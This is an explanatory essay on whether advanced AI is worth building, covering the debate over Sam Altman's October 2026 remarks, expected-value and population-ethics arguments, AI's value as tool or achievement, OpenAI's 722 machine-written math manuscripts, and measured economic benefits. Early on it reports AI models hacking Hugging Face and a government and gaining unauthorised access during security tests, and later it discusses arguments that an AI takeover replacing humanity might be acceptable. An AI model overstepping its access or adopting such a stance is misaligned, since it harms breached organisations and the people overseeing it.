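# Is Advanced AI Worth Building? Arguments about Its Value and Necessity

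## What has to be justified, and to whom

Governments, AI companies and their critics disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is worth building. Advanced AI means systems whose general capabilities match or exceed those of today's best, including systems that are still only planned. Supporters expect faster progress in medicine and science, and higher incomes. Opponents fear fraud, unemployment and concentrated power, and some fear human extinction. In October 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was unusually blunt about the trade-off between these benefits and risks.

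On 4 October the news outlet Politico published an interview in which Altman explained how his views on regulation differ from those of Anthropic, a rival developer. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted his reasoning at length in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. The bad things Altman named were major hacks, scams and other misuse. He would refuse to eliminate all of these if that meant severely limiting who may use AI, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with it.

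Altman argues that people with wide access to AI will do far more good than harm, and that nobody can prevent every harmful use without restricting access severely. In his view, severe restriction would forfeit the good and take away most people's say over the future. He concludes that access should stay wide and the world should put up with some harm while "society figures out the resilience". The first premise is a forecast, and he gave no figures for it. The premise about restriction is weaker because it ignores options between wide access and severe restriction. He was arguing against a single San Francisco laboratory keeping the technology and handing out the benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has instead proposed a regulator modelled on the US aviation authority,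 with power to require tests and audits and to block or reverse a release. Such a regulator would stop some harmful uses and leave most access alone.

Altman also said he would accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand", but not "really catastrophic risk". His example, in The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, was "a serious loss of control to AI". The events of 2026 are hard to classify this way. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Australian government. Anthropic had found four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Altman would tolerate hacks, but these were also small losses of control, and he would not tolerate a serious one. Someone who judges them by the damage done will call them bounded, but someone who considers what the same failure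 would do in a more capable system may not.

A year earlier Altman had told a podcast that he expected "some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology" (Çıtak, 2025, *Sam Altman*). The 2026 statement adds that these harms are worth accepting, which needs more support than a prediction that they will happen.

### The replies

Senator Bernie Sanders asked Altman which bad things he meant. Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis?'* prints Sanders's list: the loss of tens of millions of jobs, a mass surveillance state, a mental health crisis among children, a global financial crisis, and mass extinction. Common Dreams also reported that Altman had not said what he had in mind, but he had named hacks and scams. Sanders's question still matters because, although Altman had already ruled out extinction, he had not said whether mass unemployment or a surveillance state was acceptable,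 and these are neither scams nor losses of control to AI. Adam Carlson, founder of the polling firm Zenith Polls, made the same complaint to a wider audience, saying that people who talk of "accepting bad things" without specifying them sound insane to anyone who does not stand to gain.

Sanders wants an immediate halt to the development of advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, along with international agreements. In August he had already written to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to demand a pause, quoting their own safety pledges (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*).

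Other critics objected to Altman himself as much as to the trade. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said of him: "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us". IBTimes Australia's *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI* reports that DeSantis also doubted the benefits in health care, saying that hospitals and insurers pay for AI because they can make money from it while the patient gets "lost in the shuffle". Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, complained that the industry was asking the public to accept harm for its own "massive profits", Common Dreams (2026) reported. Kate Aronoff thought the whole argument was a diversion. In *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) wrote that it suits technology executives when the public debates their opinions and moral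 character instead of the regulation of their companies.

Two weeks before Altman spoke, Illinois governor JB Pritzker made remarks that bear on the same bargain. In an ABC News interview, *Gov. Pritzker* (2026), he called AI dangerous "on the level of nuclear weapons" and asked Congress for federal rules, but he did not want to shut it down. Mint's *AI ‘dangerous on level of nuclear weapons’* quotes his reason for not supporting Sanders's ban on superintelligence: "you're not going to be able to". His own essay, *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* (Pritzker, 2026), takes the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as its model. In November he put federal AI rules into an agenda for the incoming Democratic Congress, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* (2026). *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes how senior Democrats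 demanded new restrictions later that month, after Axios had reported on safety alarms inside AI companies.

### Four questions in one quarrel

Altman, Sanders, DeSantis and Pritzker were partly talking past one another. Their remarks bear on four questions:

1. Do the benefits of advanced AI exceed its costs?
2. Is advanced AI necessary?
3. Who may decide whether to build it?
4. Which systems, if any, should people build?

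Sanders and Altman disagreed about benefits and harms. Pritzker's doubt about a ban concerns necessity, which can mean several things. Inevitability is the claim that someone will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides. Competitive necessity is the claim that one party must build it because a rival otherwise will. Indispensability is the claim that without it we cannot achieve some important good or avoid some disaster. Pritzker argued for inevitability by pointing out that AI already exists. But superintelligence does not, so his argument also has to assume that governments could not police the step from existing AI to superintelligence.

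Whether something is necessary doesn't settle whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Two hostile states may both find it necessary to build a weapon that each would rather nobody had. Conversely, a new airport may do a region more good than harm even though the region could manage without it.

DeSantis's objection would stand even if Altman were right about the benefits, just as an airport company with an excellent business case still has no right to approve its own runway. Altman has a partial reply. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared control of AI by a few companies or people, and that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In the Politico interview, people exercise that control largely by having the technology in their hands. DeSantis means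 control by citizens through those they elect. The difference matters for people who don't use AI, because someone who has never opened a chatbot can still lose her savings to an AI-assisted scam.

Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026) reports that polls show most Americans think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) reports that Altman attributed part of the public's mistrust to poor explanation and said the industry has "not done a very good job" of it. A better explanation might change minds about the benefits, but it would not give OpenAI the authority that DeSantis says it lacks.

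### The systems in dispute

Much of the disagreement about which systems to build comes from using terms loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at them. A narrow system does one task or works in one field, such as predicting the structures of proteins. An agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts on the world with little supervision. An agent can be narrow, like a program that trades shares, and a very broad system may only answer questions.

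Legislators need more precise definitions than these, and Sanders's proposed ban shows how much the wording matters. It covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". The first criterion sets a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system only has to beat people by some margin in most domains. A system could meet it and still fall short of AGI if it failed badly at the remaining tasks. The second criterion does not mention general intelligence, so a narrow system for designing viruses might qualify. Someone could therefore support a ban on superintelligence in the ordinary sense and oppose this one, or the reverse.

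### Baseline, expected value and safety

Asking whether a system is worth building means comparing the future with it to the future without it. The future without it is the baseline, and the system's benefits and costs are differences from that baseline. The baseline may differ from today's world. For example, if a hospital would otherwise have spent the same money on something useful, the baseline includes that useful thing.

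The usual way to judge a decision with uncertain outcomes is to compute its expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a hospital network considers an AI system that reads scans for a certain cancer. Its engineers think there is a 90% chance that the system works and saves 300 lives a year, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw and causes 500 deaths before doctors notice. The expected value is 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 500 = 220 lives saved. Without the system, the network would hire nurses who would save 150 lives, so the AI system's expected value is 70 lives higher.

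Suppose a second system at the same price cannot fail and saves exactly 100 lives. It is safe by any standard, but buying it would save 50 fewer lives than hiring the nurses. Whether developers can make a system safe is therefore a different question from whether it is worth building. A safe system may give too little for its price, or give it to the wrong people, which was DeSantis's suspicion about hospitals. A risky system may be the best choice available. Safety affects the probability and size of the harms, which are only some of the terms in the calculation.

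The method has known weaknesses. It requires probabilities, which the engineers supplied in the example, but systems that nobody has built have no record of failures from which to estimate them. It also ignores who benefits and who is harmed, since the 500 people the flaw would kill need not include any of the 300 the system would have saved. And it sets no limit on risk, so a large enough benefit would justify staking everything.

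Altman's rule has two parts. The first weighs good against bad in this way and requires "orders of magnitude" more good. The second rules out such weighing where catastrophe is possible. Read literally, the second part would forbid any system with a chance of catastrophe above zero, and few people in the field put that chance at exactly zero for future systems. Altman therefore needs a threshold, which numerical models of acceptable risk try to supply.

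### Whose lives count

The most serious risk to weigh is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global financial crisis, which is on Sanders's list, could ruin millions of people but would not be existential, because societies recover from such crises. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be existential even if everyone survived.

How much weight extinction deserves depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, matter. Extinction is then the death of some eight billion people, an immense but finite loss that can be weighed against what those same people could gain from advanced AI. If it would cure diseases that are going to kill many of them, a long delay harms them too. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count,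 even if our choice decides whether they exist. Extinction then also prevents every later generation from existing, and a few decades of delay seem a small loss if they lower the risk. The impersonal view can also support building advanced AI, if we expect it to prevent other disasters or allow far more people to live.

The person-affecting view leads to what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A technology that changes jobs and cities also changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed without it, so it is hard to explain on this view what is wrong with leaving those people a ruined world. The impersonal view counts the interests of possible people, who are so numerous that their interests can outweigh every claim of living people, including a patient's claim to treatment now.

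### The main camps

Accelerationists want to build AI quickly because they think every year of delay means more deaths and less prosperity. They also think wide access and quick adaptation protect people better than restriction does.

Gradualists think advanced AI is worth having if its capabilities do not grow faster than people's ability to test it, control it and adjust to it.

Prohibitionists believe that nobody should build a machine that humanity might be unable to stop, and that narrower tools can deliver much of what people want from AI.

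Sceptics doubt that the promised benefits are real. They say the technology already harms people, while its gains are mostly forecasts by those selling it.

Few public figures fit neatly into one camp. Altman asks for light regulation and wide access, yet in September he endorsed Amodei's call to slow the pace of development. Sanders is a prohibitionist about superintelligence but asks for a pause on other advanced AI. DeSantis shares the sceptics' doubts about health care, but his other objections are about who gets to choose.

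## Is an AI system a tool, an achievement, or valuable in itself?

Altman and his critics all judged AI by its effects, such as cures, scams and lost jobs. But people value some things for other reasons. Climbers admire the first ascent of Everest as an achievement, and parents love their children for their own sake. Advanced AI might likewise be worth building as an achievement, or the systems might be valuable in themselves. In either case, even if AI's harms outweighed its benefits, that would not settle whether people should build it.

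### Means, ends and conditions

A thing has instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it brings about, as a vaccine is. It has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, as happiness seems to be. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 1996, originally from 1983) argues that the distinction between ends and means is separate from the distinction between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from another source. According to the essay, assuming that whatever has final value keeps it in all circumstances confuses the two distinctions.

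Her example comes from Immanuel Kant, and Langton (2007) explains it at length in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*. People want happiness for its own sake, but Kant thought it good only in someone with a good will, so a contented torturer's happiness is not good at all. Happiness therefore has conditional value, meaning that it is good only under certain conditions, while a good will has unconditional value because it is good under all conditions. So we can value something for its own sake and still be wrong to value it in every circumstance.

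Korsgaard extended the point to tools with the example of a mink coat. People who want a mink coat will not swap it for a plastic parka that keeps them warmer, so they do not value it merely as a means. But if humans never felt the cold, nobody would care about coats. Korsgaard later wrote more generally, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (1986), that people may choose an instrument that is also beautiful or interesting "as an end under the condition of its utility". An engineer who loves an elegant AI system for itself may also do so only on the condition that it is useful.

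Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denies that the coat has final value. He argues that its worth depends on the worth of keeping warm, and that final value cannot depend on the value of anything else. He thinks people's attachment to such objects shows sentimental value instead. Even on Korsgaard's view, the engineer's elegant system is valuable as an end only if it is useful.

### What makes something an achievement

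The difficulty of building AI might give it a value that does not depend on its use. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a summary of her book on achievement, Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in a product. The product can be worthless, as being on top of Everest is, but the process must be difficult, so reaching the summit by helicopter is not an achievement. Difficulty varies from person to person, so tying one's shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm.

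Bradford's second condition, competent causation, is that the achiever must understand her actions well enough to deserve credit for the result. This allows for luck, as in the development of penicillin, but excludes someone who struggles through a task in complete confusion.

People usually avoid difficulty, but Bradford explains its value through perfectionism, the theory that our good consists in exercising the capacities characteristic of human beings. Hard tasks exercise the will, and competent work exercises reason. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that this account relies too heavily on the will. It proposes counting any activity that fully exercises one or more of a range of such capacities, so a brilliant piece of work could be a great achievement even if it took little effort.

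On either account, training a frontier model is an achievement of the people who did it. The achievement's special value lies in their work, so that value is complete when they finish, and releasing or withdrawing the model later does not change it.

The prospect of an achievement can still be a reason to start building AGI, but Bradford's laundry example suggests it is a weak one. Washing all your clothes on a washboard is hard, and therefore an achievement, but you have more valuable hard things to do. The engineers who could build AGI could instead work on fusion power or malaria vaccines. If they would otherwise do something equally difficult, the achievement of building AGI counts for very little.

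### The argument that AI systems are only tools

The argument for giving AI systems only conditional value is short:

1. A tool is worth what its uses are worth.
2. AI systems are tools.
3. So an AI system is worth what its uses are worth, and its worth lapses if those uses fail.

In the first premise, "uses" must include possible uses, weighted by how likely they are, because a fire extinguisher is worth having even if it hangs unused on the wall for twenty years. Harm also differs from failure. A scanner that no longer detects tumours has lost its value. One that detects them but gives too many patients a dangerous dose of radiation is still useful, but it is not worth keeping because its harms outweigh its uses.

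If the argument is sound, deciding to build a system never settles whether to keep using it. It may prove less useful than expected, a cheaper tool may appear, or people may find an unforeseen way to abuse it. Owners and regulators therefore need to review the system for as long as it runs and be able to withdraw it. They should also weigh the harm withdrawal would do, for example where a hospital has come to depend on the system and let its specialists go.

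Money already spent should not count in deciding whether to continue building an AI system. Suppose a company has spent $900 million on a model, and completing and running it would cost another $200 million. If the remaining benefits to everyone come to $150 million, the company should stop, even if it has already spent $9 billion. Staff and data that it can use elsewhere do count, because they have future uses. The difficulty its engineers overcame should not count, because it made their work an achievement but did not make the model more useful.

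### Chess engines and unreleased models

Chess engines fit the argument well because their worth depends on how people use them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and today a free program on a phone plays better than any human. Winning at chess is one of Bradford's examples of an achievement, but a player who secretly follows an engine's moves skips the effort that makes it one. She also spoils the game for her opponent. If she uses the same engine that evening to find her mistakes, it only helps her.

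Deep Blue is no longer useful for chess, but museums keep parts of it. Someone might say it has final value because of its history, though Tucker would call that value sentimental. Either way, Deep Blue gained its place in history only after it was built, so that place could not have justified building it.

A company might spend two billion dollars training a model and never release it, because tests show it would help people make weapons. Training it was an achievement if the work was difficult and done competently. Whether the model has instrumental value depends on what else people can do with it. Langton points out that penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anybody discovered its powers, and an unreleased model may have valuable uses in the same sense. That value benefits nobody unless somebody finds a way to use the model safely. The company may still learn from the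 tests or use the model internally. But if it can do neither, the two billion dollars it spent are not a reason to release the model.

Keeping a model from the public does not always mean leaving it idle, as OpenAI demonstrated in October 2026.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 groups. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Most results took about as much computing as three hours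 of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who had produced the Riemann result would have won "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes him and reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists had signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, said "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

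That nobody asked for the results is a weak objection to their value. Nobody commissioned most of pure mathematics, and a theorem is just as true if nobody asked for it. The association has a stronger point about the work the results create. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and that it revised 14 others. Finding the remaining errors takes mathematicians away from other work, and checking hundreds of papers takes far longer than generating them did.

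Some mathematicians also lost the problems they were working on. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said the release had wiped out the whole research programmes of some early-career mathematicians, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. He is not neutral, because he and a colleague have accused OpenAI of using their ideas in an earlier result, which the company denies. But on Bradford's account, the loss he describes is real. People can still climb Everest when there is a helicopter on the summit, but only one person can be the first to prove a theorem. Others can still look for their own proofs, and might enjoy it as some people enjoy baking bread, but they can't easily build a career on it.

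A correct proof can have instrumental value even if nobody understands it. OpenAI supplied many proofs in a form that Lean, a program for checking proofs, can verify step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, and the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, they can rely on the theorem and use it in further work. But mathematicians want proofs largely to learn why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from a proof they don't understand. They also can't borrow its methods to attack other problems. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

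A human proof can fail in the same way. In 2012 the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki published hundreds of pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. For years hardly anyone outside his circle could follow the argument, and most specialists did not accept it. So whether a proof enlightens or merely certifies depends mainly on whether people can understand it, and a machine could write either kind.

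A human proof is also valuable as the achievement of the person who found it. The engineers who built OpenAI's model can claim an engineering achievement, but they did not prove the theorems, just as someone who designs a helicopter that can reach the summit of Everest has not climbed the mountain.

The manuscripts may still become more valuable. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding the main results, and a paper that baffles everyone today may add to the field's knowledge once someone has rewritten it. Its value therefore depends on human work that the company has not yet done.

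### General intelligence as a goal

OpenAI and several other developers explicitly aim to build AGI. If AI systems are tools, this is a strange aim, since AGI is defined by its range of abilities and not by any use. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made a similar complaint in a 2025 paper, *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*. They argued that researchers do not agree on what AGI means, so the shared goal hides disagreement about what to build and for whom. A vague goal also encourages poor science, because it is hard to tell whether an experiment has brought anyone closer to it. And researchers who expect a general system to solve everything can put off deciding which problems matter. The paper recommends setting more goals, making them specific, and giving people outside the field a say in choosing them.

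Defenders of AGI can answer that its generality is what makes it useful. The people who built the first computers could not have listed most of their later uses, and it would have been foolish to require them to. This is a good reason to build general tools when their builders have grounds to expect many uses. But it does not make generality worth having if those uses never appear, so even on this defence AGI has only instrumental value.

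In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) goes further and doubts that general intelligence has proved its worth even in humans. He measures the value of a trait by how long its possessors survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for 300,000. Cyanobacteria have lasted for billions of years. When an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs, small bodies and flexible diets helped species to survive, and no analysis that he cites finds that intelligence did. He adds that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens its own species, for example through nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. He concludes that its long-term value is an open question, and that people who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable.

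The survival figures are weak evidence. Klotz compares a whole group of species, the horseshoe crabs, with a single species, humans. The horseshoe crab species alive today are far younger than 450 million years. If we compare groups with groups, humans belong to the mammals, which have existed for about 200 million years. If we trace ancestry instead, every living thing has the same survival record, because all of them descend from ancestors that survived every mass extinction.

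The 300,000 years that humans have survived are also weak evidence of how long our species can expect to last. If a species faces a constant risk of extinction, its chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is its expected lifespan. If *T* is a million years, roughly typical of mammals, the chance of reaching 300,000 years is 74%. If *T* is 100 million years, it is 99.7%. Humans would probably have survived this long in either case, so their survival is almost no evidence for one lifespan over the other. This fits Klotz's cautious conclusion that the question is open, but it doesn't support his bolder suggestion that intelligence may do a species more harm than good. He acknowledges that the record is short and that we see only the lineages that happened to survive.

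The mass extinctions cannot settle the matter either, because no species with general intelligence was alive during any of them. Klotz also cites a finding that mammals with large brains are at greater risk of extinction, but he attributes this to their long pregnancies and small litters, which software does not have.

Klotz's argument about self-made dangers survives these objections because it does not depend on how long anything has lived, but it is still overstated. Some geologists think that the oxygen released by cyanobacteria broke down the methane that was keeping the planet warm, causing an ice age that nearly wiped out the bacteria. If so, a species can endanger itself without intelligence. And only an intelligent species can see an asteroid coming and deflect it. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his view, but replies that people have so far created dangers faster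 than they have learned to control them.

A more basic problem with survival as a measure is that it leaves out other benefits. A new migraine treatment would be worth having even if it did not help the species survive any longer. Klotz replies that claims about AI's usefulness are claims about "survival-relevant value", but most of the benefits people hope for, such as relief from pain or dull work, are not relevant to survival.

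### Knowledge and minds

Some goods that AI might produce are valuable in themselves. The philosopher William Frankena's list of such goods, reproduced in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), includes knowledge, understanding and beauty. If knowledge is good for its own sake, an AI system that explains how galaxies form is valuable even if the explanation has no practical use. But the system would still be a tool, just as a telescope is a tool even if astronomy is an end in itself. Its worth would depend on whether it gave people knowledge. By Frankena's list, the 722 manuscripts would have value for the theorems that somebody now knows, and more for any that somebody understands.

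If an AI were conscious, the second premise would be false. The life of a system that can suffer or enjoy its existence may matter for its own sake. Review and withdrawal would no longer be enough, since switching the system off might harm it. Nobody knows whether any AI system is or could be conscious, and this uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about building systems that might suffer. Even if their lives were valuable in themselves, it would not follow that we should build as many as possible, just as the value of a child's life does not mean that couples must have more children.

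On the impersonal view, however, something close to that does follow, because the lives of possible beings count. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has used this to attack the usual case for delaying advanced AI, which is that a delay does little harm compared with the loss of every later generation. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind. But AIs that killed or displaced humanity would remain, and they might build a civilisation full of beings who think and have preferences. An impartial utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing regardless of species, cannot assume that this future would be worth less than a human one. Barnett concludes that the usual case rests on an unstated preference for the human species. He still considers human extinction unacceptable, because it would be a disaster for everyone alive at the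 time, but he compares the loss of later humans to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next.

One reply is that AIs may not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would contain no wellbeing. Barnett answers that many advocates of delay accept theories under which AIs could be conscious. He thinks we know too little to say whether an AI future would be better or worse than a human one, and so should not favour either.

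But even a small difference in value between the AI future and the human one could justify delay. Suppose that a ten-year delay loses ten years of a billion-year future, or one part in 100 million, and lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point. If the AI future would be worth 99% as much as the human one, the delay gains 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the future's value, which is 10,000 times what it loses. If the AI future would be worth 101% as much, the delay instead loses that amount. The argument therefore depends on which future is better, even slightly, and "comparable" is not a precise enough answer. The AI future might be worth less because machines may not be conscious, or more because AIs could be far more numerous and far happier than humans. Barnett is right that people who make the usual case need to defend a view on this and seldom do.

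Other critics reject the impartial standpoint. They say our children will share most of what we care about because they share our genes and culture, while AIs might share hardly any of it. Barnett replies that developers train AIs on human writing, and that judging the AIs' future by "our" values begs the question. The second reply won't persuade opponents who hold that values have no authority beyond the people who hold them, since on that view there are no other values to judge by.

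AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) treats conclusions of this kind as a reason to reject utilitarianism. It argues that if AIs could get more pleasure from each unit of electricity than humans do, a utilitarian should give them everything. It also quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate, which is a guess rather than a survey result, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior. The essay proposes instead that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are, as parents do.

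That would rule out replacing humans with AIs, but it would also weaken the case for delay. People alive today have hardly any connection with humans born a million years from now, either. If distant AIs count for little because they have so little connection with us, so do distant humans, and the case against risking extinction then rests mainly on people alive now and the next few generations.

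## Benefits and costs measured so far

People have used generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, on a large scale since late 2022, and economists have begun to measure its benefits to users and its costs. Most disputes over their figures are about which baseline to use.

### Total and added benefit

Suppose a water company is considering a $10 million AI system that predicts where pipes will leak. The system would prevent $16 million worth of leaks, but the company's inspectors, who will keep their jobs either way, would prevent $9 million worth of those without it. The system's added benefit, meaning what it achieves beyond that baseline, is therefore only $7 million, so buying it would lose the company $3 million. Counting the total benefit instead would show a gain of $6 million.

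The system could pass this test and still be a mistake. If the inspectors would prevent only $5 million worth of leaks, the system would prevent $11 million more, a gain of $1 million after its $10 million cost. But the company might be able to spend that $10 million on new pipes that prevent $13 million more than the inspectors would, a gain of $3 million. Buying the system would mean giving up that gain, which economists call its opportunity cost.

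The company's accounts also leave out effects on people who are neither owners nor customers. If the system runs in a data centre that adds $2 million to the neighbours' electricity bills, the $1 million gain becomes a $1 million loss overall, although the company still makes a profit.

Adding up benefits and costs can hide who gains and who loses. Under the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, a standard many economists use, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never compensate them. A system that earned investors $50 million and cost dismissed inspectors $40 million would count as an improvement. Critics who object to the AI industry's profits could accept both figures and still object if the inspectors are not compensated.

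### What users would want in return

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss most of what users gain. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that gain. In March 2026 they offered about 1,900 American users a sum, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that half of users would settle for about $11 or less, but that the average amount users would want was $124.50.

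Multiplying that average by 115 million users and 12 months gives about $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure at $183 billion by July 2026, but the growth since March came from new users, as the average valuation fell slightly.

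About 12% of the respondents turned down even $500. The researchers counted any amount above $500 as $500, so this group accounts for roughly $60 of the $124.50. Some of them might really want thousands of dollars, which would make the $124.50 too low. Others may have refused because the offer was imaginary and they gave up no real money, which would make it too high.

The method measures the benefit chatbots add over the alternatives, since people who give them up can still use a search engine or ask a friend. But it measures that benefit for one person at a time. A student who gives up chatbots while her classmates keep theirs may fall behind, and she would want money for that even if the whole class would be just as well off without them. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found this pattern in social media in 2023. American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok while others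 stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. A survey that asks each person only about leaving alone cannot detect this problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that their total omits producers' profits, effects on scientific discovery, and harms such as addiction and lost expertise.

### From code to finished software

Programming is the use of AI that has advanced furthest, so large gains should appear there first. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Those who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as much code and made 2.8 times as many commits,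 or batches of saved changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that other people can install.

The gains shrink along the way because people still have to review the code and decide when a product is ready. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when no replacement is possible. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. Suppose that finished software depends equally on code and human work, and that the human work stays fixed. Multiplying the amount of code by *c* then multiplies the amount of software by (½*c*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3). Doubling the code would yield 21% more software, and even an unlimited amount of code would yield only 26% more.

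The extra releases have not clearly benefited users either. The same study counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them had hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover them. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

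*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such company from the inside. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it goes into the product. The study tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

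Some of that doubling might have happened without AI. When the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same months, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. This figure is uncertain because the company did not hand out the tools at random. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools gave smaller effects, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, but the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

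The company's bill for Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At 44.3 pull requests per developer, $856 comes to about $19 each. But if AI raised output 1.46-fold, each developer would have submitted about 30 without it, so the $856 paid for about 14 extra ones, at about $61 each. That is still much less than the roughly $700 per pull request for an engineer who costs $15,000 a month and submits 21.

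The $61 does not include the time colleagues spend reviewing the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but this measure would not detect slower damage, such as a growing amount of code that nobody in the company understands.

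Office workers create extra work for one another in a similar way. Kommersant's *ИИ может добавлять работы* describes a survey of 1,150 American workers, 40% of whom had received AI-generated material in the past month that was too thin to be useful. They estimated that each case took up almost two hours of their time. The researchers did not measure how much time the senders saved, so the survey does not show whether time was lost overall.

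### What companies and national statistics record

People are far more likely to say that AI has made them more productive than that it has affected their organisation's earnings. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consultancy McKinsey between 4 May and 8 June. Among those who use AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive. Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% credited it with at least 5% of those earnings and called its value significant. One in five said their organisation limits its use of AI because of running costs.

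People are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, but the finding about self-assessment still applies. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and has no obvious reason to understate the earnings from it.

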